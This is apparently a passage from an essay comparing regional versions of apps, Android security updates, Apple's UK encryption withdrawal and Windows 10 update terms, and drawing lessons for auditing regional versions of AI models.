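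Only 1.2% or 1.3% of apps differed between any two of Germany, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. The US, India and Turkey each differed from all six in more than 4% of apps. Germany is the only one of the ten countries in the EU, yet it doesn't stand out from Egypt and Bangladesh, as it should if privacy law caused most of the differences. Differences in when or how the researchers downloaded the apps seem at least as likely to explain the pattern as law or taste.

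In *FREELENS*, a longer version of the study, Guo, Nong and colleagues argue that internet freedom is a major factor, because most of the differences they found were between a country with at least partial internet freedom and a country without it. But 25 of the 45 possible pairs of countries (56%) are of this mixed kind, and they account for about 54% of the differences, so internet freedom doesn't seem to matter here.

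*FREELENS* acknowledges that the differences may be temporary but rightly argues that even a temporary one affects the person using the app. Next week's update does little for someone whose app exposes their location this week. But the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can fix a delay by releasing updates faster, whereas fixing a deliberately weaker version requires them to reverse their decision.

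### The Google Authenticator privacy screen

The main example in *Code Speaks Louder* is Google Authenticator, an app that generates one-time login codes. The American version had a "Privacy Screen" setting that hid the codes when the user switched between apps, so that nobody looking over the user's shoulder could read them. The Indian version lacked this setting, although its permissions and privacy policy were much the same.

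The Privacy screen setting was new when Guo and colleagues downloaded their copies. Android Central's *Google Authenticator redesign adds a 'Privacy screen' lock and search* reported that Google had started rolling it out with version 7.0, and 9to5Google wrote that this version was "not yet widely rolled out". The news was out by August 2024, about two months before the downloads.

The simplest explanation is that India still had the old version. Two months is a long time for a rollout, though, so the difference could have been deliberate. The version number of the Indian copy would help to settle this. If India had version 7.0 without the privacy screen, Google had probably left the screen out or switched it off there.

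A better test would use several accounts in each country and repeat the downloads weekly for a few months. If two accounts in Delhi got different versions on the same day, the cause would probably be a random rollout. If every account in India still lacked the feature after three months and two further updates, researchers could reasonably call the Indian app a regional version.

### How many of the differences affect security

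*Code Speaks Louder* counted 2,443 differences in features and found potential security or privacy implications in 2,018 of them (82.6%). The share is high partly because the definition of an implication is broad. An extra advertising library counts because it may track users. A missing licence check also counts, although these checks mainly stop people using apps they haven't paid for. *FREELENS* warns against treating the implications as confirmed vulnerabilities.

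Of the same 2,443 differences, 364 (15%) concerned advertising and other ways of making money, and 249 (10%) concerned the interface. When Guo and colleagues sorted the differences again for *FREELENS*, the interface had the largest share (21.9%), followed by the app's core workings (15.2%) and advertising (13.9%). Neither paper gives a separate share for language. These figures overlap with the security figure, because a new advertising library can be both a way to make money and a privacy risk.

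Figures from Kumar and colleagues imply that at most 88 apps, or 1.6% of those they could download, differed between countries in encryption, signatures or dangerous permissions. Counting extra trackers as a security difference would add at most 118 more. So probably only a small share of popular apps are clearly less secure in some countries, though each may have millions of users.

Some of the privacy differences were deliberate. Kumar and colleagues found 71 Google apps whose privacy policies had extra clauses for EU law only in the EU and for California's law only in the US. Guo and colleagues describe a GPS app that showed users in some countries a consent form and a link to its privacy policy, while users elsewhere got only Android's standard permission request. The developer had already built the form, so showing it to everyone would have taken very little work.

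### Delays in Android security updates

Google normally publishes security fixes for Android every month, but a phone's maker has to adapt them to each model, and a mobile carrier may then test the result before its customers get it. Researchers found that in the United States in the late 2010s, makers and carriers added a median of 24 days, and phones then took a median of 11 more days to install the update.

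How long a phone waits for a fix depends heavily on the maker's schedule. Typical delays have been 41 days for phones that get fixes every quarter and 63 days for those that get them twice a year. For some models still under support, fixes took as long as 300 days.

Microsoft found better results among the 100 most common Android models in Intune, its service for managing employees' devices. Most had an update available in the month Google announced the fixes or the month after. Phones that employers manage are probably newer and more expensive than average, so this finding may not apply to, for example, second-hand phones in Lagos.

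Phone makers also prepare separate software for different regions and carriers, so the same model can get a fix in one country before another. Differences in which phones people buy may have a larger, though indirect, effect. If most people in a country buy cheap phones that get fixes twice a year, the country will have a long patch gap even if no company has decided to treat it differently. Price then explains part of the delay, and its effect is hard to separate from that of region.

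Small differences between versions can also have lasting effects. Android 4.4.4 came out about eight months after Android 4.4 but kept receiving security fixes for 22 months after 4.4 stopped getting them, so people whose phones never got this minor update lost nearly two years of protection.

### Advanced Data Protection in the UK

Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When it is on, only the user's devices hold the keys to their backups, photos and notes, so Apple can't read these files or give them to the police. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK. Newspapers had reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, including that of people in other countries.

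Apple could immediately block new users in Britain, but it couldn't switch the setting off for existing users there because it didn't have their keys. Apple said these users would have to turn it off themselves, by a date it would announce later, to keep using iCloud. Passwords and health data stayed end-to-end encrypted for everyone.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order, this time limited to British users' data. Apple had withdrawn the setting in the UK eight months earlier and was still not offering it there.

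Supporters of the order argue that it lets police with a warrant get evidence from a suspect's backup, while critics argue that a criminal who breaks into Apple's systems, or a dishonest employee, might be able to read the same files. Nobody outside the government can weigh the benefit against the risk very well, because the order is secret.

The withdrawal can also affect people outside the UK. An ordinary iCloud backup contains the key to the user's synced messages. If a journalist in Berlin has Advanced Data Protection and her source in Leeds doesn't, Apple may be able to read their conversation using the key in the source's backup. In the attacks on export-grade encryption, the attacker had to downgrade the victim's software, but the journalist's conversation can be exposed while she is still using the strongest version available.

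### Windows 10 updates in Europe

Regional law can also give people more protection. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, when many people still used it, often on computers that couldn't run Windows 11. The company offered consumers another year of security updates. In most countries they could get the updates for about $30, for Microsoft loyalty points, or for free if they backed up their settings to Microsoft's cloud.

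Euroconsumers, a consumer group, objected that Microsoft was using security updates to push people towards its other services, and questioned whether the Digital Markets Act allowed this. In September 2025 Microsoft dropped the backup requirement in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). People there could get the updates free if they signed in with a Microsoft account at least once every 60 days.

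The UK is outside the area, so a user in Dundalk only had to sign in, while one just across the Irish border in Newry had to back up her settings, spend points or pay. Both could get the same security fixes, so the European terms made people safer only if they led someone to enrol who otherwise wouldn't have. That is quite likely for people who distrust cloud storage or put off anything that involves a payment.

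The Digital Markets Act is also the law Apple blamed when it withheld its AI features from the EU. It can therefore both delay products and improve the terms on which people get security fixes. Whether it makes Europeans safer overall depends on which products it delays and which fixes it affects, details that a general verdict on regulation would leave out.

### What should carry over to AI models

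Unfinished updates should cause almost the same problem for AI models. AI companies also release models and features gradually, so someone who compares a model's answers in two countries could mistake an unfinished rollout for a regional version. Only repeated tests with several accounts per country can show whether a difference lasts.

Many safety differences between AI versions will probably be side effects of changes made for other reasons. App developers changed their advertising and interfaces for different markets, and some of those changes affected privacy. An AI company that adds a local shopping partner or a cheaper subscription in one country could similarly give its assistant access to more personal data there, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. A safety review limited to changes labelled as safety changes would miss these differences.

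The UK examples suggest that rich countries may not get the safest version of an AI model. British users lost an Apple protection that people in many poorer countries kept, and they had worse terms for Windows updates than people in Bulgaria. Both differences resulted from a particular law, or the lack of one, and had nothing to do with how much the customers were worth to the company.

Findings that 5% or 11% of apps differ by country can't be used to estimate how many of the main chatbots do. Thousands of developers publish popular apps, and Google gives all of them a simple tool for releasing different versions in different countries. Only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and testing each new set of weights costs them a lot.

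Delays like those in Android updates should mainly affect models that customers run themselves. A ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model, much like a phone maker, has to adapt and test fixes itself, and some ministries will do so only twice a year or not at all.

The biggest difference between regional apps and regional AI models is that outsiders can check less of the models. Guo and colleagues could identify the chain of functions that one country's app had and another's lacked. Researchers could use the same method to compare the ChatGPT app from two countries, and might find that one lacks an age-verification screen. But they would learn nothing about the weights or classifiers, which stay on OpenAI's servers, so they would have to study those by comparing answers.

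Even the full weights of two open-weight versions would reveal less than the code of two apps. A researcher can tell within minutes whether the weight files are identical, but if they differ, she can't tell which questions the model will now refuse by reading the billions of numbers in them.
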